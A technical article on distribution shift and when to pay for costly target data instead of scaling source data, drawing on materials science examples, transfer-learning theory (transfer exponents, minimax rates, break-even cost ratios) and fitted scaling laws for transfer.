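# Costly data under distribution shift: targeted experiments or general scaling

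## What distribution shift is and why some data is expensive

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model's training data came from and the conditions in which people use the model. A network that performs well on scans from one hospital may perform badly on scans from another because the scanners and patients differ. Source data comes from the old or general conditions and is usually plentiful and cheap. Target data comes from the conditions in which the model must work and is often scarce and costly. When a model fails under shift, people can spend money on general scaling or on targeted experiments. General scaling means adding source data, model size or computing time without aiming at a particular target. A targeted experiment is a measurement made to obtain target data for a known gap.

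Materials science offers a fairly clear example, because models are trained on calculations but their users want to predict laboratory measurements. Chemists want to know a crystal's formation energy, the energy that its elements release or absorb when they combine, because it helps them judge whether the compound can exist. A computer can estimate it with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, released 118 million such calculations as training data. Reents, Bercx and Pizzi (2026), in *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs*, pooled two published collections of laboratory measurements, dropped doubtful entries, and ended with 1,384 measured compounds to compare with their main set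 of calculations. OMat24 has about 85,000 calculations for each of these measured compounds, although many of the calculations are for distorted copies of the same crystals.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The input (a crystal) is $x$, and the answer (its formation energy) is $y$. The source conditions have a distribution of inputs $p_S(x)$ and a relation between input and answer $p_S(y|x)$; the target conditions have $p_T(x)$ and $p_T(y|x)$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation stays the same. Under concept shift, the relation changes.

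The crystal model faces both. OMat24 contains only periodic bulk structures, most of them with fewer than 20 atoms in the repeating unit, and it leaves out surfaces, point defects and compositions that depart from whole-number ratios. Real samples are less orderly. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Ten solidified as disordered relatives of the predicted crystal, with two or more elements mixed on sites that were separate in the prediction. These disordered crystals are unfamiliar inputs for a model trained only on perfectly ordered ones.

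Concept shift occurs when the crystal is the same but the answer differs. Reents and colleagues found that standard DFT energies differed from measured ones by more than 170 meV per atom on average (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). Most of this error is in one direction, with the computed energies about 130 meV too high. They attribute only a few tens of meV to the fact that the calculations describe absolute zero and the laboratory measurements do not. Much of the rest comes from known faults in the DFT approximation, such as overestimating how strongly the atoms in an oxygen molecule bind, which makes the values for oxides inaccurate.

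*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives a medical example of the same kind of shift. A model learns to predict "remission" or "complications" for flu patients, and later the people who label the outcomes count more things as complications. Some of the old answers are now wrong, even though the patients have not changed.

Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift fails when target inputs lie where the source has none. If nobody has computed the energy of a disordered alloy, for example, there is no source answer to compare with the target answer. Their fix pairs target inputs with nearby source inputs and compares the answers within each pair, so it needs labelled data (inputs with their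 answers) from both source and target.

### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Target inputs without answers often cost almost nothing. A laboratory can list the compounds it plans to make before it makes any. To check for covariate shift, it can mix that list with the source crystals and train a second model to tell the two groups apart. If the model succeeds, the inputs have shifted. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the same classifier to correct for the shift. The classifier gives an estimate of the ratio $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, and weighting each source example by this ratio makes the crystals that resemble the target count most in training. The method uses no target answers, but it does require that every kind of target input had some chance of appearing in the source. Otherwise the weight would be infinite. For example, if the source contains only perfect crystals,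 reweighting them cannot supply the missing disordered ones.

A list of the target inputs is useful even when source data is unlimited. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a worst-case result in which a learner that ignores those inputs fails however much labelled source data it receives, even though the relation between inputs and answers is the same in the source and target.

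Concept shift can't be detected from the inputs alone. The laboratory's list would be the same whether the DFT values were 130 meV too high, correct, or 50 meV too low. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Someone who knows the source distribution and the target inputs completely can work out a model's accuracy on the target if and only if a further assumption fixes $p_T(y|x)$ uniquely.

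Their example takes two classes whose inputs form two bell curves, and changes the proportions in which the curves are mixed. This change could mean that the relation from input to answer stayed fixed, or that each class kept its own distribution of inputs and only the class frequencies changed. Both interpretations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so the inputs alone can't be used to tell which is correct. But they imply different error rates for every classifier, so a method that is right under one interpretation is wrong under the other.

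There are exceptions, but they all rely on an assumption to make up for the missing answers. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) studies when unlabelled target inputs can improve predictions in a linear causal model where a hidden common cause produces both kinds of shift. But *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that without labels, nobody can verify assumptions about the relation between inputs and answers.

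Physics can supply such an assumption. Reents and colleagues replaced the standard energies with those of a model trained on a more accurate form of DFT. The error on held-out compounds fell from about 178 to 85 meV per atom, without any measurements in the training. They then fitted a correction to roughly 1,100 measured compounds, which brought the error down to 49. Correcting the standard energies directly with the same measurements gave 52, so the measurements alone could provide nearly all of the improvement. Measurements were also needed to show that the more accurate DFT had helped. An error much below 50 would be hard to confirm, because the measurements have an uncertainty of about 25 meV and can differ between databases by more than 70.

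### What a target example costs

A rough formula for the cost of one usable target example is

$$\text{cost per usable example} = \frac{F}{m} + \frac{c}{s},$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost of equipment and protocol, $m$ the number of usable examples that the set-up eventually yields, $c$ the cost of one attempt, and $s$ the share of attempts that succeed. It leaves out time, and it leaves out the things that money can't buy.

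Fixed costs make the first measurement of a new kind much more expensive than the hundredth. According to *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), existing robotic laboratories for solid-state synthesis work in ordinary air, which rules out many halides and other compounds that air would spoil. Anyone who needs data on those compounds must first pay for a different laboratory. In medicine, the setup can be mostly organisational. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) note in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that collaborations to share data between hospitals come only after years of planning.

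The time and money needed for a single attempt vary widely. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that synthesizing one small molecule can take up to six months and cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. It also describes an automated facility that makes tens of compounds a day, with average success rates between 50% and 88% depending on the reaction. Each usable compound therefore takes an average of two attempts at the lowest rate and about 1.14 at the highest.

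Attempts to make new materials fail more often. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose arc melting because it is cheap and fast, but only three of their 34 attempts, about one in eleven, produced a previously unreported ordered crystal that a database had predicted to be stable. All 34 outcomes are labels for a model that predicts which compounds will form, but a chemist who wants to measure the energies of new ordered crystals has only three samples.

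Some failures are discovered late. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, first reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Critics who re-examined its X-ray data concluded that none were new, since many were probably known compounds in disordered form. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the laboratory has since corrected its count to 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days and marked four earlier successes as inconclusive. The original cost per compound did not include this later checking.

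Turnaround time, from the decision to run an experiment to usable data, is different from throughput. Di Gianluca and colleagues held their best samples at 1000 °C for a week. A richer laboratory could buy enough furnaces to anneal a hundred samples at once, but the annealing would still take a week. Queues add to turnaround time because design software now produces candidate materials much faster than laboratories can evaluate them.

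Other limits on data remain however large the budget. Measuring five-year survival takes five years. A hospital may see too few cases of a rare disease to train a model on. It is unethical to withhold a life-saving treatment to collect data on what happens without it. Sometimes the data exists, but its owners won't share it. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* that materials laboratories have little incentive to publish results they regard as confidential.

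Buyers facing these limits are tempted to use substitute data. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but only by using differences unrelated to the disease, such as age, hormones and diet. The company had paid for real laboratory samples but still had no target data for healthy older men, one of the two groups the test had to distinguish.

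### General scaling and the power law

More source data does usually help, at a rate that slows in a regular way. In many settings the error $E$ follows a power law in the number of examples $n$:

$$E(n) = D\,n^{-\alpha} + C.$$

The first term shrinks as data accumulates, at a rate set by the exponent $\alpha$. The second term, $C$, is the error that remains however much data one adds. When $n$ counts source examples, $E$ is error on the target, and the amount of target data is fixed, $C$ is the transfer gap.

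Minami and colleagues fitted a two-variable version to the density of polymers (plastics and their relatives). They trained networks on $n$ simulated polymers, adjusted them on $m$ measured ones, and obtained

$$R(n,m) = (0.0192 + 0.338\,n^{-0.265})\,m^{-0.239} + 0.0535.$$

With all 71,068 simulations and 601 measurements, the formula gives an error of 0.0615. Doubling the simulations lowers it to 0.0608, and infinitely many would lower it only to 0.0577. Because the exponent is 0.265, halving the part of the error that simulations can remove takes about 14 times as many simulations. Doubling the measurements instead lowers the error to 0.0602. Neither kind of data reduces the last term, 0.0535, so adding more of both can remove at most 0.008 of the error.

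For crystals, *DPA4* (2026) shows how much general scaling reduces error on the source distribution. Across six model sizes trained on OMat24, from 54 to 1,474 hours of processor time on a high-end chip, the energy error on held-out calculations fell from 18.7 to 9.4 meV per atom. The last fourfold increase in compute accounted for 0.4 meV per atom of that drop. These are in-distribution errors, measured against more DFT calculations. A model that reproduced DFT perfectly would still have DFT's 170 meV disagreement with laboratory measurements.

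Under covariate shift, by contrast, models trained on broad source data can evidently handle some unfamiliar inputs, provided that the same physics governs them. Barroso-Luque and colleagues report that models trained on OMat24 have successfully predicted energies for defects and grain boundaries, neither of which the dataset explicitly contains.

In *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications*, Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) paired 43 simulated polymer properties with 61 measured ones and tested whether more simulated data improved prediction of the measured property. It clearly did in 635 of the 2,623 pairs, about a quarter, including pairs with no obvious connection. Pre-training clearly did harm in fewer than 7%. For thermal conductivity, which had only 39 measurements, the curve flattened at around 10,000 simulated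 polymers. The researchers suggest that once a curve goes flat, the computing time is better used elsewhere. Simulated data may be cheap per example, but the full database took about 100 million node-hours on a supercomputer over four years.

### Choosing between the purchases

Possible purchases can then be compared by estimating how much target error each would remove, and dividing that by its cost in dollars and by the number of months it takes. Polymer density shows how much the best choice depends on price. In this example, a simulation costs 1 dollar and 71,068 dollars are available. The prices are invented, but the errors come from the fitted formula.

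| Purchase | Error afterwards | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 71,068 simulations at 1 dollar | 0.0608 | 0.0006 |
| 710 measurements at 100 dollars | 0.0601 | 0.0014 |
| 71 measurements at 1,000 dollars | 0.0612 | 0.0002 |

Even for one property and one model, the better choice can depend on the price of a measurement. The targeted experiment removes twice as much error as general scaling at 100 dollars a measurement, but a third as much at 1,000 dollars. For a small purchase, the better choice changes when a measurement costs as much as 221 simulations, the exchange rate that Minami and colleagues calculated.

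Accounting for delay can reverse the ranking again. If a manufacturer loses 20,000 dollars a month by acting on bad predictions, an experiment that takes six months adds 120,000 dollars in losses to its direct costs, so a somewhat worse remedy that is ready in two weeks may be the better buy. This only holds if the quick remedy removes the error that causes the losses. If the cause is an unknown concept shift, a larger model of the same kind would be ready quickly but would not stop the losses.

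Both estimates need at least a few target labels because, as Garg and colleagues proved, the size of the target error is unknown without them. So a small pilot experiment is often worth paying for, even when most of the budget turns out to be better spent on general scaling.

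## Theory of how many cheap examples replace one target example

Minami and colleagues estimated the exchange rate of 221 simulations per polymer measurement by fitting a curve to data they already had. Learning theorists have worked out how such rates behave more generally, given some measure of how the source and target differ. In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) calculated the lowest error that a learner can guarantee from given numbers of source and target labels, and the cheapest way to buy enough labels to reach a required error. Their results cover binary classifiers.

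In an invented example, a manufacturer uses 20 coatings, each of which cracks above its own unknown temperature. A model must predict whether a given coating cracks at a given temperature. In use, temperatures are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. A target label comes from a furnace test at a random temperature in that range and costs $500. A source label comes from an old service record and costs $1.

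### The transfer exponent

The excess error of a classifier $h$ is its error rate minus the error rate of the best classifier in the class $\mathcal{H}$ that the learner chooses from. It is written $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ under source conditions and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ under target conditions. If the model places every cracking temperature 0.05 too high, its target excess error is 0.05, because it misclassifies 5% of temperatures.

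The transfer exponent $\rho$ is the smallest number for which some constant $C$ satisfies

$$C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h) \ge \mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho} \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}.$$

This inequality means the target error is at most $(C\,\mathcal{E}_S)^{1/\rho}$. Halving this bound requires halving the source error when $\rho$ is 1 and reducing it by a factor of eight when $\rho$ is 3.

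Suppose the service records thin out just above each cracking temperature, because parts that overheat usually overheat by a lot. Specifically, suppose the share of a coating's records within a distance $t$ above the threshold is $t^{\gamma}$. A threshold placed $t$ too high is wrong for a share $t$ of the temperatures in use but only $t^{\gamma}$ of the records, so the transfer exponent equals $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, the nearest cracked part in 10,000 records for one coating would be about 0.01 above the threshold, about as close as 100 furnace tests would get. With $\gamma = 3$, getting that close would take a million records.

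Hanneke and Kpotufe use this example, without the coatings, to show that transfer is asymmetric. In the opposite direction, the exponent is only 1. Evenly spread furnace tests cover the region near the threshold well, so they are good training data for a model that will be used on inputs like the service records. A distance measure that is the same in both directions can't capture this asymmetry.

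The exponent can also be below 1, which makes a source example more useful than a target example. This happens when the source inputs are concentrated near the boundary between the two answers, or when the source labels are less noisy, for example when the source is careful laboratory data and the target is messy field data. At an exponent of one half, 100 source labels would replace 10,000 target labels.

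The exponent depends on the class of classifiers as well as on the data. Suppose the class contains only straight boundaries through the origin, and the source and target inputs lie on spheres of different sizes around it. The exponent is then 1, even though the source and target share no inputs and reweighting the source examples is impossible. Only the angle of the boundary matters, and it can be learned from either sphere. Older theory used divergences, which measure the largest difference between source and target over all classifiers, and these can greatly overstate the harm from the shift. For a single threshold at 0.5, with source inputs spread evenly over 0 to 2 and target inputs over 0 to 1, the usual divergence is 0.25. Bounds based on it would leave an error of that size no matter how much source data there is. But the exponent is 1, and source data works about as well as target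 data, up to a factor of two.

Estimating $\rho$ directly would take labels from both sides. A related quantity, the marginal transfer exponent $\gamma$, uses only inputs. It compares how often a classifier disagrees with the best source classifier $h^*$ on source and on target inputs:

$$C\,P_S(h \ne h^*) \ge P_T(h \ne h^*)^{\gamma}.$$

Without label noise, the two exponents are equal. With noise, $\rho$ can be as large as $\gamma/\beta_S$, where $\beta_S$ is a number between 0 and 1 describing the source noise. When $\beta_S = 1$, a classifier's extra error is proportional to how often it disagrees with the best classifier. At lower values, labels near the boundary are close to coin flips, which makes the boundary harder to find. The target has its own noise parameter, $\beta_T$.

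### The smaller of two errors

The minimax rate is the error that the best possible learner can guarantee on the hardest problem with given exponents. For $n_S$ source labels and $n_T$ target labels it is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{n_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\ \left(\frac{d}{n_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity, defined as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 20 for the coatings because a set of thresholds can produce any pattern of labels at one temperature per coating, but can't label a coating as cracking at a low temperature and surviving a higher one. Without noise, the expression simplifies to the smaller of $(d/n_S)^{1/\gamma}$ and $d/n_T$.

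To show that no learner can do better, Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a family of source-target pairs that produce almost indistinguishable samples but have different best classifiers. For any learner, at least one pair in the family leads to an error of this order with probability at least about 2%. Their proof covers noise parameters below 1, so it reaches the noise-free case only as a limit.

Oddly, the formula implies that a learner loses almost nothing by ignoring one of its two samples. Without noise, $n_S$ source labels are equivalent to $d\,(n_S/d)^{1/\gamma}$ target labels, which is their effective sample size. The error is roughly $d$ divided by the sum of this number and $n_T$. The larger of the two numbers is at least half their sum, so dropping the smaller one at most doubles the error, and the theory disregards constant factors such as two.

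A manufacturer would still use the service records. At $\gamma = 2$, 8,000 of them are worth about 400 furnace tests, and either set would give an error of about 0.05. Using both could reduce the error to about 0.03. The result therefore describes how error scales, and is a poor reason to discard data that the manufacturer has already paid for.

A learner who wanted to drop a sample would also have to know which one. Training a model on each sample and comparing the two on 400 held-out target labels leaves an uncertainty of about 0.05, which could hide the advantage of a very large source sample. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method avoids this choice by using both samples. It takes all classifiers whose error on the target sample is not detectably worse than the best, and picks the one with the lowest error on the source sample. This method comes within logarithmic factors of the better rate and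 does not require the exponent as an input.

### The break-even cost ratio

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest excess error that the buyer will accept. The number of labels needed from each side alone is

$$n_T^* = \frac{d}{\epsilon^{\,2-\beta_T}}, \qquad n_S^* = \frac{d}{\epsilon^{\,(2-\beta_S)\gamma/\beta_S}},$$

and the optimal cost is the price of the cheaper of these two purchases. Nothing is gained, up to constants, by mixing them. Without noise the numbers are $d/\epsilon$ and $d/\epsilon^{\gamma}$.

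For the coatings, $d$ is 20, and the manufacturer accepts an error of 0.05. It needs 400 furnace tests, or 20 per coating, which locate each threshold to within about a twentieth of the range. They cost 200,000 dollars. What the service records would cost depends heavily on $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Source labels needed | Source cost | Target cost | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | $8,000 | $200,000 | 20 |
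| 3 | 160,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 | 400 |
| 4 | 3,200,000 | $3,200,000 | $200,000 | 8,000 |

The last column follows from setting the two costs equal. If a source label costs $p_S$ and a target label $p_T$, then

$$p_S\,\frac{d}{\epsilon^{\gamma}} = p_T\,\frac{d}{\epsilon} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{p_T}{p_S} = \epsilon^{-(\gamma-1)}.$$

The complexity $d$ cancels. A furnace test costs as much as 500 records, so records are the better purchase only when the break-even ratio is below 500. They are better at $\gamma = 2$, slightly better at 3 and much worse at 4.

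The ratio also depends on how accurate the model has to be. If the manufacturer halves the permitted error to 0.025, the tests cost 400,000 dollars. At $\gamma = 3$ the records now cost 1.28 million dollars, so the tests become the less expensive choice. The switch happens at an error of about 0.045, just below the original limit. Whenever $\gamma$ is above 1, cheap data is relatively better for getting a rough model than for refining it.

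This ratio is an average over all the examples bought, whereas the figure of 221 simulations per polymer measurement was the number needed to match one additional measurement. For example, at $\gamma = 2$ and an error of 0.05, a test replaces 20 records on average, but a buyer who already has 8,000 records would need about another 40 to match one additional test.

### Buying without knowing the exponent

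The table is of little use to a buyer who does not know $\gamma$. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an algorithm that comes close to the optimal cost anyway. It needs a supply of target inputs without labels, roughly $(d/\epsilon)\log(1/\epsilon)$ of them. For the coatings this is a list of about 1,200 combinations of coating and temperature, which costs nothing. The buyer then proceeds in rounds:

1. Spend 1 dollar on source labels and 1 dollar on target labels, rounding up to a whole label. Double both amounts in every later round.
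2. Find all classifiers that fit the target labels about as well as the best one does. If they disagree so little that the best one's excess error must be below $\epsilon$, stop and use it.
3. Find all classifiers that fit the source labels about as well as the best one does, and run them on the unlabelled target inputs. If none of them disagrees with the best-fitting one on more than a share $\epsilon/4$ of these inputs, stop and use the best-fitting one.
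4. Otherwise start another round.

The third step works because the best classifier is, with high probability, among those that fit the source labels well. If all of these classifiers nearly agree on the target inputs, the source-trained classifier must nearly agree with the best one there. The buyer never has to estimate $\gamma$, because a large exponent shows up as continued disagreement on the target inputs.

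If we ignore the constants in the two checks, a buyer facing $\gamma = 2$ would stop after 13 rounds, with 8,191 records and 28 furnace tests, at a total cost of about 22,000 dollars. At $\gamma = 4$ the buyer would stop after 18 rounds, with 539 tests, at a total cost of about 532,000 dollars. Each total is a little under three times what a buyer who knew the exponent would have paid, and the extra cost seems reasonable given that this buyer didn't know it.

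The cost functions may include bulk discounts, but a large set-up cost is harder to handle. The first round includes a target label, so the buyer has to pay for the furnace immediately, even if the records alone would have been enough.

### More flexible models and noisier labels

Thresholds are a very restrictive class. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, had earlier studied the nonparametric case, in which the relation between input and answer can take any reasonably smooth form and the learner takes a vote among the nearest labelled examples. Their exponent, also called $\gamma$, describes how quickly source examples run out in small neighbourhoods of target inputs, and here 0 is the easiest value. The two samples together are worth

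$$n_S^{\,d_0/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)} + n_T$$

target labels, where $\alpha$ measures smoothness and, in the simpler of their two settings, $d_0 = 2 + d/\alpha$, with $d$ now the dimension of the target inputs.

With three-dimensional inputs and $\alpha = 1$, a million source labels can replace a million target labels at $\gamma = 0$, 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$, and 1,000 at $\gamma = 5$. An exponent of 1 arises when the source varies in one more dimension than the target, for example when the old data covers many pressures and the new application uses only one. If the target has the extra dimension instead, the exponent is infinite and source labels add almost nothing. This happens when a model trained on perfectly ordered crystals is applied to disordered samples.

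The number of source labels needed to replace one target label again rises with the required accuracy. At $\gamma = 1$, replacing 1,000 target labels takes about 4,000 source labels, or four per target label, while replacing 100,000 takes a million, or ten per target label.

Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that unlabelled target inputs can't improve these rates, since their lower bound holds even for a learner who knows both input distributions exactly. But the inputs can save money on labels. Their procedure requests a target input's label only if too few of its neighbours are already labelled. With a million source labels and $\gamma = 1$, it will probably request none if there are fewer than about 31,600 target inputs, ignoring constants. The rates suggest that up to about 100,000 target labels would add little, so with a pool between these two sizes, the procedure may buy labels that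 hardly help.

*Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) covers the case where source and target inputs have almost the same distribution but the labels differ in quality. One example is crowdsourcing, where many amateurs label images cheaply and a few experts label them well. This is a mild form of concept shift, because the probability of each answer changes but the more likely answer does not. The paper's relative signal exponent, again written $\gamma$, limits how much weaker the source labels can be. If experts choose the right answer with probability $\tfrac12 + s$, amateurs must choose it with probability at least $\tfrac12 + C s^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 2$ and $C = 1$, if experts label an image correctly 90% of the time, amateurs must do so at least 66% of the time. If experts are right 60% of the time, amateurs may be right only 51% of the time.

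The effective size of the source sample is then

$$n_S^{\,(2\beta+d)/(2\gamma\beta+d)},$$

where $\beta$ is the smoothness and $d$ the number of features. With $\beta = 1$, four features and $\gamma = 2$, a million amateur labels are worth about 31,600 expert labels. Cai and Wei's classifier also works without knowing the exponents, at the cost of logarithmic factors.

### When the best source and target predictors differ

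All of these results assume that the best source classifier is also a best classifier for the target. Under a stronger concept shift it isn't. Suppose the thermometers behind the service records all read too high by 0.1. More records then locate the wrong thresholds more precisely, and the error never falls below 0.1. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a corresponding bound for a method that uses the source-trained classifier unless the target labels contradict it. Up to constants, the error is at most the smaller of

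$$\mathcal{E}_T(h_S^*) + \left(\frac{d}{n_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho'}} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{d}{n_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}},$$

where $h_S^*$ is the best source classifier and $\rho'$ is a transfer exponent that measures target error relative to $h_S^*$. The term $\mathcal{E}_T(h_S^*)$ is an error floor that no amount of source data removes. If the floor is above the permitted error, the break-even ratio is infinite.

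An error floor increases the number of records needed even when it is below the permitted error. If the thermometers are off by only 0.02 and the manufacturer accepts an error of 0.05, the records have to bring the rest of the error down to 0.03. At $\gamma = 3$ that takes about 741,000 records instead of 160,000, and the furnace tests become cheaper.

The buying algorithm's source check cannot detect this because it uses no target labels. The 28 furnace tests that the buyer acquires along the way at $\gamma = 2$ are a useful safeguard. If the source-trained model is wrong 10% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 28 tests contradicts it. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the chance is only 43%.

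Some concept shifts have enough structure that a few target labels can correct them. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, describe medical records that label a person as at risk of a disease only if a doctor has tested them and found a risk. Most people have never been tested. If 30% of those at risk have been tested, a person whose true risk is 50% appears in the records to have a risk of 15%, and a classifier trained on the records with the usual cut-off of 50% would miss almost everyone at risk. But the records still rank people correctly by risk, so a small random sample of properly tested people is enough to adjust the cut-off.

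Reeve and colleagues allow a different distortion in each of several subgroups, provided that the source probability rises with the target probability within each one. Their method learns the ranking from the source data, and the subgroups and cut-offs from the target data. Its error falls more slowly than in the settings where the best source and target classifiers agree, and they show that no method can avoid this. In those earlier settings, source data alone would eventually suffice and target labels only speed up learning, but here target labels are necessary to locate the cut-offs.

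Biased source data can be worth pooling while target data is scarce, even though the bias puts a floor under the error. *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) gives the best achievable error for estimating a set of parameters, when the bias of each source is known, as the squared bias plus a variance that shrinks as the pooled sample grows. With one source, the best choice is to use either the target data alone or all the data pooled. For 20 parameters, unit noise and a bias of 0.1, even unlimited source data stops helping once there are about 2,000 target measurements, because the estimate from the target data alone then has a variance no larger than the squared bias.

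### Where the assumptions give way

A minimax rate describes the hardest problem in a class, and the problem at hand may be much easier. Suppose the coatings' cracking is slightly random near the threshold, so that the probability of cracking rises steadily through one half. An estimated threshold that is off by $t$ then causes an excess error of only about $t^2$, because the coatings it misclassifies were almost equally likely to crack or not. At $\gamma = 2$, direct calculation shows that about 8,000 records would still bring the excess error to 0.05. But the buying algorithm's source check counts every disagreement as a full error, so it would not pass until there were at least 3.2 million records. The general formula for $n_S^*$, which allows for still worse cases, gives 1.28 billion. The buyer would instead stop after about 1,800 furnace tests, which cost 900,000 dollars, although 8,000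 dollars' worth of records would have been enough.

The rule that one sample can be ignored also comes partly from worst-case analysis. *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (Zhou and Yang, 2025) instead fixes the source and target distributions and considers a learner estimating a smooth curve in one variable. The target inputs are evenly spread, and the source inputs become rare near one end. For a source density proportional to $x^3$ and smoothness $\beta = 1$, a million source examples alone give a squared error of about 0.001, up to constants, as do 31,600 target examples alone. Both together give about 0.0003, which would take about 178,000 target examples without the source data. Combining them helps because the target examples cover the end where source examples are rare, and the source examples cover the rest.

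Zhou and Yang find this gain only when the source thins out quickly enough and the target sample is smaller than the source sample, but not too much smaller. In the example, the gain appears with about 1,000 to a million target examples. That range covers many realistic budgets, so combining cheap data with a moderate number of targeted experiments can do better than the earlier theory implies.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model trained on source data using target data, has a similar regime. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026) analyse fine-tuning for linear models whose true coefficients are the same for source and target data. They identify conditions under which the error falls at a strictly faster rate with both datasets than with either alone. In their model, the source sample must grow more slowly than the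 target sample, and the source inputs must vary in more directions than the target inputs. When source data is plentiful and target data is scarce, these conditions don't hold, and the error falls only at the rate of the better single dataset.

They also find that, within this regime, the best way to train the source model does not depend on the target, so several targets can share one source model and its cost. The coatings calculation charged all the records to a single application. At $\gamma = 4$ the records cost 16 times as much as the furnace tests for that application, but a manufacturer with more than 16 such applications that could all use the same records would spend less by buying the records.

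The comparison is also uncertain because the constant $C$ in the definition of the exponent multiplies the number of source labels, and nobody knows $C$ in advance. At $\gamma = 3$ the records cost 160,000 dollars and the tests 200,000, so an error of a factor of 1.3 could reverse the decision. Only large cost differences, such as those at $\gamma = 2$ and $\gamma = 4$, are worth acting on.

A single exponent may also be too crude a summary. According to *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026), Hanneke and Kpotufe have since replaced it with a "weak modulus of transfer", the largest target error a classifier can have when its source error is within a given limit. This modulus is a curve and need not follow a power law. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026), Weill and Wang derive an effective number of source labels that accounts for an unknown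 covariate shift, for a method that uses no target labels. They train candidate models on half of the source data and a separate model on the other half, use the separate model's predictions as stand-in labels for the target inputs, and keep the candidate that fits these labels best. Their guarantees exclude concept shift.

The assumption of a fixed class of classifiers is harder to relax. General scaling usually includes making the model larger, which changes both $d$ and the exponent. A richer class may contain classifiers that agree on every source input but disagree on the target, which makes the exponent infinite. If the learner also has to choose the class from the data, *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* cites earlier work showing that it can't always match the rate of a learner who knew the right class. The checks in the buying algorithm also require searching through every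 classifier that fits well, which is not feasible for a large neural network, and Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical. For neural networks, fitted scaling laws have to replace these formulas.

None of these costs includes turnaround time. The buying algorithm is sequential, so if each batch of furnace tests takes a week, it runs one round per week and takes 13 weeks at $\gamma = 2$ and 18 at $\gamma = 4$. A buyer who knew the exponent could order everything at once. Starting at 500 dollars a side instead of 1 dollar would cut the two waits to five and nine weeks. Larger steps between rounds would shorten them further but risk a larger overshoot in the last round.

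## Fitted scaling laws for dividing a budget

For large neural networks, researchers estimate the exchange rate between source and target data by experiment. They train many models on different amounts of each, measure the error on the target, and fit a curve to the results. They can then use the curve to decide how to divide a budget.

### Effective data transferred

An early version expressed the benefit of source data in units of target data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models saw only Python. Others learned from English text first (pre-training) and were then fine-tuned on Python. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the amount of extra Python that a model trained on Python alone would need to match a pre-trained model of the same size. For $D_F$ characters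 of Python and a model with $N$ parameters (its adjustable numbers), they found

$$D_T = 19{,}000\;D_F^{\,0.18}\,N^{0.38}.$$

With 300,000 characters of Python and 40 million parameters, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 475 times the Python the model was trained on. The measured multiple was closer to 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide.

A hundred times more Python multiplies $D_T$ by 2.3, and a model ten times larger multiplies it by 2.4. General scaling was therefore a strong alternative to target data for this shift. But the formula fits only when target data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what a model needs to get within about 1% of its best possible loss. With abundant Python, small pre-trained models did worse than models trained on Python alone.

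They suggest a cheap test for anyone deciding whether to collect more of the expensive data. It involves fine-tuning the model on 1% and 10% of the existing target data, fine-tuning smaller models on all of it, and comparing how much performance drops. If cutting the data to a tenth hurts performance as much as cutting the model to a third of its size, ten times more data should help about as much as a model three times larger.

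All the models pre-trained on English used the same 24 billion characters of it, so the formula can't be used to decide whether more source data is worth buying.

### Synthetic images and the transfer gap

In *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer* (2021), Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues also varied the source data. They pre-trained vision networks on up to 64,000 computer-rendered images of 3D objects, whose labels come automatically from the rendering. They then fine-tuned the networks on small sets of real photographs, such as 12,000 from the ImageNet collection.

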